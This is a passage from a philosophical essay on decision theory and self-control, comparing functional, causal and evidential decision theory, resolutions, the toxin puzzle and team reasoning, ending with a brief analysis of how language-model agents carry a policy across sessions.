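The agent should therefore pay, even though it is already safe. It uses its arrival to identify which output it is choosing, but not to rule out dying in the desert. In this respect it resembles an updateless agent.

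Critics think the agent should rule that possibility out. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a similar case in which someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT she should refuse, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't have targeted someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since she is already facing blackmail and can't choose not to be. He accepts that neither side can prove its view from premises the other shares.

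### The benefits of commitment at no cost

A causal agent would want a contract that forced it to pay the driver. The contract would raise its expected value from −$990,000 to −$10,990, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. An agent that follows FDT gets the same improvement without a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents do not need costly precommitment, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act. They add that ordinary precommitment requires foresight as well as resources, whereas an agent can apply FDT to a problem it never expected.

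The claim rests partly on the fact that a deterministic procedure returns the same answer when it receives an identical problem at another time or place (Topper, 2020, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*). The agent in the desert can work out what it will do in the city by working through the problem it will face there, and the driver can do the same.

Only the commitment device is free. The agent still has to hand over the $1,000, and this is worthwhile only if the driver is accurate enough. If she is right with probability a, paying is better when

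a > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000

or about 50.03 per cent. The agent should refuse to pay a driver who guesses at random.

Other cases require much greater accuracy. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a computer program from publishing a secret, which would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who always pays loses $1,000. Someone who always refuses loses nothing unless the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09 per cent of those who refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and is the better policy. At 0.11 per cent it would cost $1,100, and the victim should pay. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011 per cent, which does not fit its own arithmetic.)

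What FDT recommends also depends on how the predictor works. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an agent that follows FDT should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Similarly, the agent would have no reason to pay a driver who judged hitchhikers by their nationality.

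### Recurring temptation

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to an agent that values getting fit at $1,000,000 and each day without exercise at $1,000. Fitness takes a few dozen visits to the gym. Under CDT, the agent always stays at home, because it doesn't think going today will make it go on other days. Under FDT, the agent sees that its later decisions will match today's if nothing relevant distinguishes them. It should therefore expect to keep going if it goes today and to keep skipping if it skips today, so it goes.

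The same reasoning applies to the choice between 60 now and 100 a day later. If one output determines today's choice and ten more, the agent should resist, because it values resisting every time (99.0) above yielding every time (91.9). EDT gives the same result when the signal strength is 1.

A long record does not weaken this reason the way it weakens the evidential one. The agent can be nearly certain that its procedure returns "resist" and still imagine it returning "yield", which would mean yielding on the later occasions too.

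The agent would still prefer to yield today and resist afterwards. It can follow that plan only if today differs from later days in some relevant way. The date alone is not enough, because the agent could treat the next date as equally important when it arrived. If its procedure makes an exception for whichever day is "today", the agent will yield every day.

The number of choices left is a more serious difference, because resisting is not worthwhile when only a few remain. If the agent decides separately for each number of choices left, backward induction leads it to yield from the start, as it can under EDT. This does not happen in an open-ended series, because the agent faces the same problem each time. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another choice, and one output of its decision procedure determines every choice, the agent should resist.

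The agent has no such reason when a temptation comes only once and nobody predicts it. Its output then determines only one act and its effects, and the agent's present values favour yielding. It should therefore yield under FDT, as it should under CDT and EDT.

The agent's earlier self can be the predictor, however. The worker on her coffee break skips the first episode if she expects it to lead to a second. Her earlier self is in the driver's position, and letting her watch the first episode is like giving her the ride. Suppose that after the first episode she values two episodes at 3, one at 2 and none at 0, and that her earlier self forecasts her choice correctly with probability a. Her expected value is 2a if her procedure returns "stop", and 3(1 − a) if it returns "watch another", because she then gets two episodes only when the forecast is wrong. She should therefore stop if a is above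 0.6.

This works only if the worker makes her forecast by working through the reasoning she will use later. If she just looks at how often she has stopped in the past, she is more like MacAskill's predictor, and her forecast does not depend on the procedure in the way FDT requires.

### Three psychological conditions

For one output to settle a series of choices, the agent has to meet three conditions:

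- It still runs the same procedure on the later occasions.
- The later inputs, including its values, are alike in every respect that matters to the procedure.
- The conclusion it reaches moves it to act.

A person can endorse FDT without meeting the first condition. She may use it to plan her week but decide by appetite when the cake is in front of her, so the procedure that returned "resist" during planning does not make the choice. Her plan may still influence her through memory or habit, but a causal theorist can count that influence too.

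She may instead use FDT at the moment of temptation, conclude that she should resist, and give in anyway, in which case the third condition fails. Suppose getting fit takes 36 visits to the gym, she has exactly 36 chances to go, and she acts on her conclusion only 80 per cent of the time. Her chance of making every visit is about 1 in 3,000. Even after the first visit, her remaining chance of getting fit is worth only about $406, less than the $1,000 she gave up to go. If she acted on her conclusion 95 per cent of the time, her initial chance would be about 16 per cent, worth $158,000, and the attempt would be well worthwhile.

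Self-prediction therefore remains important under FDT. The agent needs to know whether it will carry out the answer its procedure returns, though it does not need to forecast which answer that will be. A long record of concluding "resist" and then yielding is good evidence that it will yield again.

Changes in values affect the second condition. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the smoking problem in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking. They treat someone who enjoys it and someone who does not as running different decision functions because their utilities differ. By the same standard, an agent planning five days ahead and an agent with the 60 at hand have different inputs. The first can return "resist" without determining what the second will do, so FDT does not make an agent resolute.

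A recurring preference reversal does less damage, because the agent has much the same values each time it is tempted. A permanent change in values is harder to handle, as when the worker stops caring whether she finishes her work. Suppose the series has no end, but after each choice there is some chance that the agent's values or procedure will change permanently. Its present output then settles only the choices it makes before the change. A 10 per cent chance of such a change has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance that the series ends, so the agent should still resist. If the chance is 20 per cent, resisting until the change is worth only about 8.6, less than the 10 gained by yielding now, so the agent should yield.

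Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. A program that runs unchanged on the same inputs can meet all three conditions more reliably than a person can. It may stop meeting them if its developers alter it between choices.

### When two processes compute the same function

MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same procedure. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. They compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function if it means "positive" in the foreign country. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure would then depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation,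 and so would what the agent should do.

He also argues that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process can run many procedures at once. Part of the US economy might therefore match the agent's procedure under a suitable interpretation, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its own choice.

Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, replies that other decision theories face similar problems. EDT, for example, has trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. In his view, FDT at least addresses the problem directly. His reply does not solve the problem for FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for discovering what depends on a procedure, which their formula takes as given.

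For a single person's choices, how finely we distinguish one problem from another matters more than how we interpret symbols. Resisting a biscuit on Tuesday looks like the same problem as resisting one on Wednesday, but resisting a cigarette may not. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different answer to one problem should hold its answers to other problems fixed. If it holds them all fixed, and every small difference makes a new problem, the agent considers each temptation separately and loses its reason to resist. If it lets them vary, it may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

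MacAskill raises a related worry that if a predictor gradually becomes less like a simulation of the agent, a tiny difference must at some point change what the agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker dependence when a predictor's model is imperfect, and an agent could treat its own later choices similarly. Let s be the probability that its present output also settles a later choice. If s is the same for all later choices, and the agent will otherwise yield, it should resist when s exceeds G / W. The signal strength d had to meet the same threshold under EDT, so the agent again needs to estimate how closely its choices are related. It also has to make sense of being uncertain whether two procedures are the same, which is hard if MacAskill is right that there is no fact of the matter.

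The supposition itself poses another difficulty. If a procedure returns "resist" on certain inputs, that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns "yield" on them is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the task can't be impossible, because mathematicians reason comfortably about an unproved conjecture and its negation, one of which must be false. But a mathematician does not yet know which one is false, whereas an agent may know what its procedure returns. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that resists, which is not a mathematical claim.

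### Newcomb's Revenge

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, answers with a case that he calls Newcomb's Revenge. An agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, and the transparent box holds $1,000. This time, a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, including agents that follow FDT. If the predictions are perfect, the payoffs are as follows:

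| Choice in the original problem | Payoff there | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that expects to meet one of the two problems does better as a one-boxer only if the chance of meeting the original is above about 50.03 per cent. Schwarz sees no reason to think either is more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge fails this test because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that the demon in each case favours agents with a certain disposition, so he doesn't see why one case should count as less fair. Yudkowsky and Soares's test does distinguish the cases, but they admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Without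 one, it is hard to tell whether the test identifies the right problems or just the ones in which FDT does well.

One reader of Schwarz's post replies that people constantly decide whether to trust one another, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems a better defence, but it makes the case for FDT depend on what the world is like. Schwarz still doubts that Newcomb-like problems are common, because people care about integrity and one another as well as their own payoffs. In his earlier post, he suggests that someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission can refuse a blackmailer under CDT. By the same reasoning, a person who hates breaking her own rules may resist temptation without FDT, because she prefers not to yield.

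MacAskill proposes judging acts and characters separately, both by their effects. On this view, the hitchhiker acts wrongly if it pays after arriving, but it is right to be the kind of agent that pays. A causal theorist could similarly say that it may be good to be someone who resists temptation, even if resisting on a particular occasion is a mistake.

### The bomb

MacAskill also describes a case in which following FDT is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent learns from a note that the predictor expected it to take the right box, so the bomb is in the left one. The agent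 is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

Under FDT, the agent should take the left box. If its procedure returned "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb and it would save $100. The tiny risk of death would outweigh that saving only if dying were worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one. Taking the left box violates this principle.

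A commenter on his post points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. An agent that sees a bomb would then know it was in a different situation from the simulation, and it could take the right box without violating FDT. The objection therefore works only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

Demski accepts that FDT recommends the left box in that version. He argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged across everything that could have happened. Nearly all agents that would take the left box never see a bomb and keep their $100. But MacAskill's agent does see one, and it gains nothing from the others' outcomes. The hitchhiker who has reached the city is in the same position with far less at stake, so anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should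 pay but MacAskill's agent should avoid the bomb has to explain the difference.

Resisting a recurring temptation does not require this kind of sacrifice. The later choices are still open, so the agent does not have to act for the sake of an outcome it knows did not happen. The worker who stops after one episode because her earlier self predicted she would stop does have to make this sacrifice, since she has already watched the first episode and can't lose it by watching another.

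### Recasting the theory as commitment

FDT can also be understood as a theory of commitment. Before meeting the driver, agents that follow CDT, EDT or FDT would all bind themselves to pay if doing so had no downside. A person could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Once in the city, she would pay to keep this commitment. This explanation doesn't require paying to be the best act available to her, or her choice to affect the driver's earlier judgement. It separates the theory of which acts are rational from the theory of which commitments to make and keep.

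Schwarz calls the same idea pre-emptive binding. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents could bind themselves this way. But he thinks an agent that had done so would no longer be deciding when the time came, and would just carry out its plan like an automaton.

The two theories also differ about predictions made before the commitment. A causal agent has no reason to commit itself to rewarding a predictor whose judgement it can no longer influence, whereas an FDT agent may still have to do so. The difference may matter little for people, since hardly anyone has studied them closely enough to predict how they would act.

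Someone can approve of a commitment in general and still doubt that they would keep it when the stakes were high. Some people who find the proposal attractive say that they would give up a few hundred dollars, or even more, to honour it, but would never burn to death for it. They accept that this limit would leave them slightly worse off on average. A good predictor would foresee that they would take the right-hand box, so they would lose only $100.

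The commitment is also vague about which situations it covers. This makes it easier to accept, because a person can decide later that she never meant to include anything absurd. But if she can set its limits at the moment of choice, she can also decide that it doesn't cover whatever is tempting her, the way people break a personal rule "just this once".

A single temptation is harder still, because the person preferred the larger, later reward when she made the commitment but prefers the smaller, sooner one when she has to keep it. She can call keeping it loyalty to her earlier self, but then she needs a reason to be loyal that does not come from her present preferences. The toxin puzzle raises a similar problem about whether someone can rationally carry out an intention after she has already gained the benefit of forming it.

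## Resolutions, intentions and acting as a team over time

Under the evidential argument and Ainslie's personal rules, an agent has a reason to resist temptation because its present choice bears on its later ones. Other philosophers look for a reason that doesn't depend on this link. In their view, an agent may resist because it has decided to, or because resisting is best for the person over time. They have to explain what moves the agent at the moment of temptation, when it would rather have the smaller reward.

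### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan it most prefers at the outset and then carries it out. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he argues that standard expected utility theory should make room for agents that coordinate with their future selves in this way.

He argues mainly by comparing a resolute agent with a sophisticated one at each point in time. The sophisticated worker watches nothing on her coffee break, while a resolute one would watch one episode and stop. Since she always prefers one episode to none, resoluteness leaves all of her time-slices better off.

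McClennen's comparison supports resoluteness only when the agent would otherwise give something up to avoid the temptation. The worker gains from being resolute because she would otherwise give up the first episode to protect herself from the second. But someone tempted to buy a house against her better judgement may have no way to protect herself. If she were sophisticated, she would foresee buying the house and then buy it. She prefers that outcome while she is tempted, so a resolution against buying would leave that time-slice worse off.

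The worker also has a difficulty at t2, because her only options then are one episode and two, and she prefers two. Thoma points out in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* that if the worker cared enough about what was best across all her time-slices, she would already have ranked stopping first.

### Gauthier's two questions

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that we judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts. On this view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even if the agent would prefer a different act at the time. He developed the idea from David Hume's example of two farmers. Farmer A's field is ready to harvest before Farmer B's. Both would do better by helping each other than by working alone, but A would do best by accepting B's help and giving none in return. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

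They could avoid this outcome if A could sincerely assure B that he would return the favour. Gauthier therefore has A ask himself two questions when his turn comes:

1. How well would I have done if I had never given an assurance?
2. How well will I do if I act on it?

A should keep his word unless keeping it leaves him worse off than if he had never given it. The worker can apply the same test to a resolution to stop after one episode. Without the resolution she would have watched nothing, and by keeping it she gets one episode. Even at t2 she prefers one episode to none, so she should stop. Her reason for stopping is a general practice of keeping any resolution that passes the test.

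Thoma objects that the farmers' preferences stay the same while the worker's change. Decision theorists commonly assume that an agent acts well if it does well by its present preferences. If that is right, the worker at t2 will think Gauthier's procedure is worse than one that lets her resolve to watch two episodes and then do so. Gauthier's procedure is best only by her preferences at t1.

Gauthier later suggested that a tempted agent should follow its "vanishing point" preferences, the ones it has about similar choices in the future. Even at t2, the worker prefers to stop after one episode tomorrow. But Thoma replies that the worker would rather follow those preferences every day except today than follow them every day. The same exception threatens personal rules. Someone who breaks a personal rule at least loses some confidence in her later choices, but Gauthier's procedure includes no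 such penalty.

### Refusing to reopen the question

Holton thinks temptation often changes what a person judges to be best, as well as what she wants. If she reconsiders while tempted, she will probably decide to yield. He therefore recommends resolutions, intentions that people form specifically to overcome later inclinations. Someone who has resolved to eat one biscuit answers "No" when a friend offers her another, without considering whether she would like it. According to Gold, Holton considers it rational to stand firm when doing so shows a tendency that is reasonable for the person to have.

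This takes effort. A review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his claim that the effort uses up willpower much as physical resistance uses up muscular energy. On this account, the resolution itself motivates the person, as long as she can avoid thinking about the question.

Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Someone who no longer sees why she should refuse a biscuit may also not see why she should protect her intention to refuse it. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that giving her further reasons for the second intention will be insufficient, because temptation makes the reasons for yielding so vivid.

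Gold adds that a person who remembers her resolution can easily infer that her judgement has shifted, since she made the resolution in anticipation of that shift. She then has to stand by a decision that she suspects she now disagrees with. Holton accepts that if she reopens the question, it would be rational for her to change her mind. Bermúdez's chief objection to Holton is that people seem able to reconsider a resolution under temptation and rationally reaffirm it.

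Counting the resolution as an additional reason for resisting would let a person give herself a reason to do anything, however pointless, by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most want to avoid it. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the puzzle that remains without this remedy, in which yielding looks rational given the person's present desires but irrational given her resolution.

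The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a norm of diachronic continence, under which a person should now do what she earlier intended to do at this time. Kenny Easwaran and Reuben Stern reply that rationality can't forbid her from reconsidering when that has almost no downside or even benefits her, for instance by relieving boredom.

Bratman's later account allows her to reconsider her resolution. He suggests that many people want to govern their own lives over time and value this for its own sake. If such a person reconsiders, she finds that her present judgement conflicts with her plans and with this aim. She may also foresee that she will regret yielding. These considerations can lead her to keep her resolution, but they would not move someone who lacks the aim. Bratman accepts that rationality doesn't require anyone to have it, although he thinks that people who plan have good reasons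 to keep it.

### Decisions that guide without manipulating

Some ways of keeping to a decision bypass the person's judgement. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, imagines a philosopher who decides to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment. She could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink, and she would then spill it by choice, but for a reason unrelated to the lecture. Or she could spill it because she decided to and still finds it worth doing. Ferrero counts only the last as acting on a genuine decision. The threat is a precommitment, and he thinks it manipulates her.

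A decision of the last kind can look powerless. Ferrero cites Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to quit. When he sees the gaming table again, he realises that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, explains how a remembered decision can still guide a person. It gives her a reason to do as she decided without weighing the arguments again, which saves her effort. She may rely on this reason only if she is justified in believing that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated again. The decision therefore has the same kind of authority as a reliable colleague's finished calculation, and it does not create a new reason out of nothing.

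The same condition makes the decision useless to the tempted worker. If she deliberated afresh at t2, she would choose the second episode, so she can't rely on what she decided at t1. Ferrero remarks that precommitments especially suit people who expect to resist their own decisions. His account could help the worker only if it required fresh deliberation to be free from the influence of temptation. It would then need an independent way to tell which of her judgements temptation had distorted.

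### The toxin puzzle

In temptation, both the intention to resist and the act of resisting bring the agent something it wanted in advance. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which only the intention is useful. A billionaire will pay someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She will receive the money tomorrow morning and can keep it whether or not she drinks. Suppose she would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness.

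| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | $995,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | −$5,000 | $0 |

At midnight she knows that by the afternoon she will be better off not drinking, whether or not she has won the money. It is hard to intend an act while expecting to have no reason for it, so she may be unable to form the intention that would make her rich.

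Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, compares the agent in the toxin puzzle with a contestant in Newcomb's problem who wants to have a one-boxer's temperament while the predictor makes its prediction, then undergo an unplanned change of temperament and take both boxes. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, constructs a mathematical model of the best course of action and finds that its recommendation is irrational.

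The accounts of planning lead to different answers. By Gauthier's test, the person should drink, because being ill with $1,000,000 is better than never having formed the intention. She can foresee that she will drink, so she can form the intention and collect the money. McClennen's comparison also favors drinking, since a sophisticated chooser would get nothing. Under Ferrero's condition, the decision has no authority in the afternoon, because fresh deliberation would lead her not to drink. Someone with a firm habit of not reopening questions might be able to form the intention, but she would drink only because she had avoided thinking about it.

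Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin after the money has arrived. If they are right, an intention isn't worth carrying out just because it was useful to form. The worker may still have reason to stop after one episode, because stopping gets her something she wanted at t1 and will want again at t3. A theory can therefore reject drinking the toxin and still support resisting temptation, as long as the reason to resist is the benefit of resisting itself.

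### The person as a team

Natalie Gold's theory offers such a reason by changing the question the worker asks at t2. In ordinary decision theory, the worker asks, "What should I do now?" Gold's alternative, in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, is for the worker to ask what the person over time should do, and then do her part in it.

The idea comes from a theory of cooperation between people. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can see that "all defect" is a poor answer to "What should we do?" A player who reasons as a member of the team finds the best combination of actions and does her part. Similarly, a time-slice that identifies with the whole person can conclude that it should resist, even though yielding would be better for the time-slice itself. This identification motivates it, so it doesn't need to treat its choice as a sign of anything.

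Identifying with the person is more than caring about one's later selves. In Gold's example of studying for an exam, tonight's time-slice might care equally about all the others and still not study, because it expects too few of them to do their part. Andreou describes people in a similar position as impartially benevolent free riders, who care about everyone's good but contribute nothing because each person's contribution seems to make hardly any difference.

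Gold also argues that intentions are useful because it would be too demanding to expect every time-slice to work out the best plan. Instead, an earlier time-slice can act as director, like a football coach who tells each player what to do. It stores the plan in memory, and a later time-slice that identifies with the person can follow it. Recalling the plan may also remind the later time-slice that it belongs to a person with longer-term interests, which makes it more likely to identify with that person.

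Some time-slices will fail to identify, and the director can allow for this. Suppose that passing an exam is worth 30 to the person, that she has to study on two evenings to pass, and that each evening costs her 10. Let ω be the probability that tomorrow's time-slice will identify with her and study if she studies tonight. Studying tonight costs 10 and gives her a chance ω of gaining a further 20, so it is worthwhile if

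20ω > 10

or when ω is above 0.5. Gold calls this circumspect team reasoning. It relies on self-prediction, but ω is not a signal strength, because it does not compare what studying and not studying tonight would indicate about tomorrow. The best team plan may also include occasional lapses, which a personal rule that requires the same act every time would forbid.

Some indirect evidence supports the theory. The psychologist Daniel Bartels and his colleagues found that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient, and that weakening this feeling makes them less patient. Gold acknowledges that feeling more connected might only make people care more about their later selves, without making them reason as a team. She also notes that people with borderline personality disorder tend to have both an unstable sense of self and severe impulsivity. Her theory would explain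 why the two occur together, but so might other features of the disorder.

The theory doesn't explain why a time-slice ought to identify with the person. Yielding best serves the time-slice's ends, while resisting best serves the person's. Gold accepts that instrumental rationality, which concerns the choice of means, can't settle whether to yield or resist, because the ends depend on who the agent takes itself to be. If benefits alone could justify identifying with a larger unit, the agent might have to identify with humanity instead. Gold suggests two other reasons to identify with the person. Many projects, such as staying healthy, make sense only to someone who regards herself as persisting over time, and a person might also have Bratman's aim of governing her own life.

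### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma doubts that time-slices can owe each other cooperation at all. She presents the difficulty as a dilemma about how separate they are.

Suppose first that they are separate agents. The worker at t2 never promised to stop and had no say in the resolution, because she did not exist at t1. She is like Farmer A if he returns from a rest to find that B has harvested half of A's field unasked. Returning the favour might be kind, but A isn't irrational if he refuses.

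If the time-slices are instead stages of one agent, the worker has simply changed her mind. In *Negotiating with myself*, Thoma (2016) mentions that she used to dislike driving and dropped any plans to avoid it once she came to enjoy it. She also imagines a man who owes his neighbour a favour, but the neighbour now despises him and wants no help. He seems to have no reason to force his help on her. An agent that has changed its mind is in the same position, since the other party to the agreement no longer wants it kept.

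To cooperate, an agent's time-slices would have to be united enough for the later one to recognise the resolution as its own, but not so united that its preferences replace the earlier one's. Thoma can't see how both conditions could hold.

Gold replies that a time-slice's preferences do replace those of the time-slice before it, but the person's judgement of what is best stays the same throughout. A time-slice that identifies with the person acts on that judgement, so it isn't obeying a stranger or honouring an abandoned preference. This answers the dilemma for time-slices that identify with the person, but a time-slice that doesn't has still made no mistake about means and ends.

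Pettigrew, in his review of the volume edited by Bermúdez, suggests a position between the two extremes. In some activist groups, members take turns to run the group for a month. Whoever is in charge may give extra weight to her own preferences but must also consider everyone else's. Suppose that the time-slices at t1 and t3 each value stopping after one episode at 2 more than watching two, while the time-slice at t2 values watching two at 1 more than stopping. If the time-slice at t2 counts itself w times and each of the others once, it should stop when

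2 + 2 > w

It can therefore give itself almost four times the weight it gives each of the others and still have to resist. If it leaves out t1, on the grounds that the past is over, the limit falls to twice their weight.

The calculation favours resisting, but it assumes that the time-slice must consider the others. Members of an activist group accept that rule when they join, but a time-slice never agreed to it. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality does not require a person to serve past and future preferences she doesn't care about. Pettigrew's proposal is a reasonable way for a person to govern herself, but it needs a further reason why she must.

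### Preferences and underlying desires

Thoma thinks the puzzle arises because decision theorists treat present preferences as the final standard. A preference normally sums up a person's underlying desires, but it can do this badly. The worker at t2 may prefer the second episode even though, all things considered, she still cares more about finishing her work. In that case she should stop, because her desires support stopping.

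Pettigrew distinguishes the worker's evaluative preferences, which are her considered judgements, from her motivational preferences, which move her to act. Only her motivational preferences switch at t2. Her evaluative preferences still give her a reason to resist, but they do not ensure that she will, because her motivational preferences now favour the second episode. Thoma accepts that the remaining problem is one of motivation.

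On her solution, the arguments of McClennen and Gauthier fail, for the reasons already given, if the underlying desires change along with the preferences. The arguments are unnecessary if the desires stay the same, because those desires support resisting even without a plan. She allows one exception, in which a person's desires fit two rankings equally well. A policy of sticking to one ranking can then keep the worker from giving up the first episode, which both rankings place below stopping after one.

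The desires may not be stable, and stable desires don't always favour the earlier plan. Thoma borrows an example from Andreou in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect what she cares about more accurately than her resolution did.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou is more optimistic about resoluteness, which she defines as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. She begins with the objection that commitment is redundant if the agent prefers the option anyway, and irrational if it doesn't. She replies that agents can get some benefits of cooperation and self-control only if they can commit themselves to an option they disprefer. If rational agents can be resolute, using external precommitment may be "needlessly roundabout",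 and they would need it only to make up for irrational lapses.

Andreou also questions Gauthier's contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating. What someone is doing at a given moment, such as saving for retirement, usually extends beyond that moment. She therefore distinguishes between evaluating something as a whole and evaluating it moment by moment, and argues that acts and ways of deliberating get the same verdict if we evaluate both in the same way. This helps when a series of small indulgences adds up to an outcome the person never wanted, but it helps less with the worker at t2, who prefers the two-episode afternoon even when she considers it as a whole.

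### Three cases compared

The table compares what each account implies when an agent is already tempted. It covers cases where the agent meets the temptation only once, has often failed to resist before, or learns something that makes its plan pointless.

| Account | Single temptation | Long record of yielding | Plan made pointless by news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential argument | No reason to resist | Little reason to resist | Drop the plan |
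| Personal rules | No reason, unless a wider rule applies | Little confidence left to protect | Drop it if the exception is credible |
| Gauthier's test | Resist only if the plan passes | Same as for any record | May require keeping it |
| Holton's resolutions | Resist | Resist, but may fail | Drop it if the agent notices the news |
| Team reasoning | Resist, if the agent identifies | Depends on the goal | Drop the plan |
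| Underlying desires | Resist, if they are stable | Resist, but may fail | Drop the plan |

The non-predictive accounts have their clearest advantage when a temptation occurs only once. The house buyer can ask what is best for her over time, or what she really cares about, and neither answer depends on her meeting a similar temptation again. Gauthier's test does not help her, because without the resolution she would have bought the house, and while she is tempted she prefers that to keeping the resolution.

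A bad record matters less than under the predictive accounts, at least when each act of resistance brings its own benefit. A worker who has watched a second episode on a hundred afternoons can still finish today's work by stopping today. When a goal needs her to cooperate on many occasions, her record matters again, as it does for the student whose ω is below 0.5. A bad record also gives her reason to doubt that a resolution, or her considered judgement, will be enough to move her. Peterson and Vallentyne's complaint that resolute choice suits only people with perfect self-control therefore applies to planning, since a person with a bad record should hesitate to start an episode if she is relying on a resolution.

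Suppose a colleague messages the worker after the first episode to say he has finished her work. Stopping would gain her nothing, and she would like to watch another. By Gauthier's test she should still stop, because without a resolution she would have watched no episodes, and one is better than none. The test compares keeping the plan with never having made it, so it can miss a better plan that the news made possible. A strictly resolute agent would make the same mistake unless its plan included an exception for such news.

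The other accounts handle the message more easily. Under Ferrero's condition, the decision loses its authority as soon as she has reason to think she would now decide differently. For an evidentialist, watching the second episode today is little evidence of what she will do on days when she has work to finish. Holton's account needs more care, since a person who refuses to reconsider might also ignore the message. A reasonable tendency not to reconsider would let her respond to news while disregarding a craving, but she has to tell them apart while she is tempted. That is easier with her colleague's message than with the thought that a longer break would help her work better, which she could easily have invented.

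## How far language-model agents keep to a policy

A language-model agent is a program that generates text in response to other text and acts on what it generates, for example by running code or sending messages. It may face the same kind of temptation in thousands of separate sessions, often with no memory of the others. Whether it follows a single policy across them depends on what connects its choices.

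### What carries over between sessions

An agent's weights are the numbers that developers set during training, and they determine how likely it is to give each possible response. Its context is the text it receives before it responds, including its instructions and the session so far. Some agents can also store notes outside the model and read them later.

| Link between choices | Later in the same session | New session with stored notes | New session without memory |
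|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context | Yes | No | No |
| Stored notes | Yes | Yes, if the agent reads them | No |

When an agent starts a session without memory, only its weights carry over from earlier sessions. The new session may begin with the same instructions, but whoever runs the agent supplies those regardless of what it did before.

Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, so its choice doesn't form a habit, as a person's might, unless developers later train it on the record. Under CDT, an agent without memory therefore has no reason to resist temptation for the sake of its later choices, unless its act changes something that later sessions will encounter. Under EDT it may have a reason, because the weights can still give it a lasting trait or a shared decision procedure, which would make its present choice evidence about later ones.

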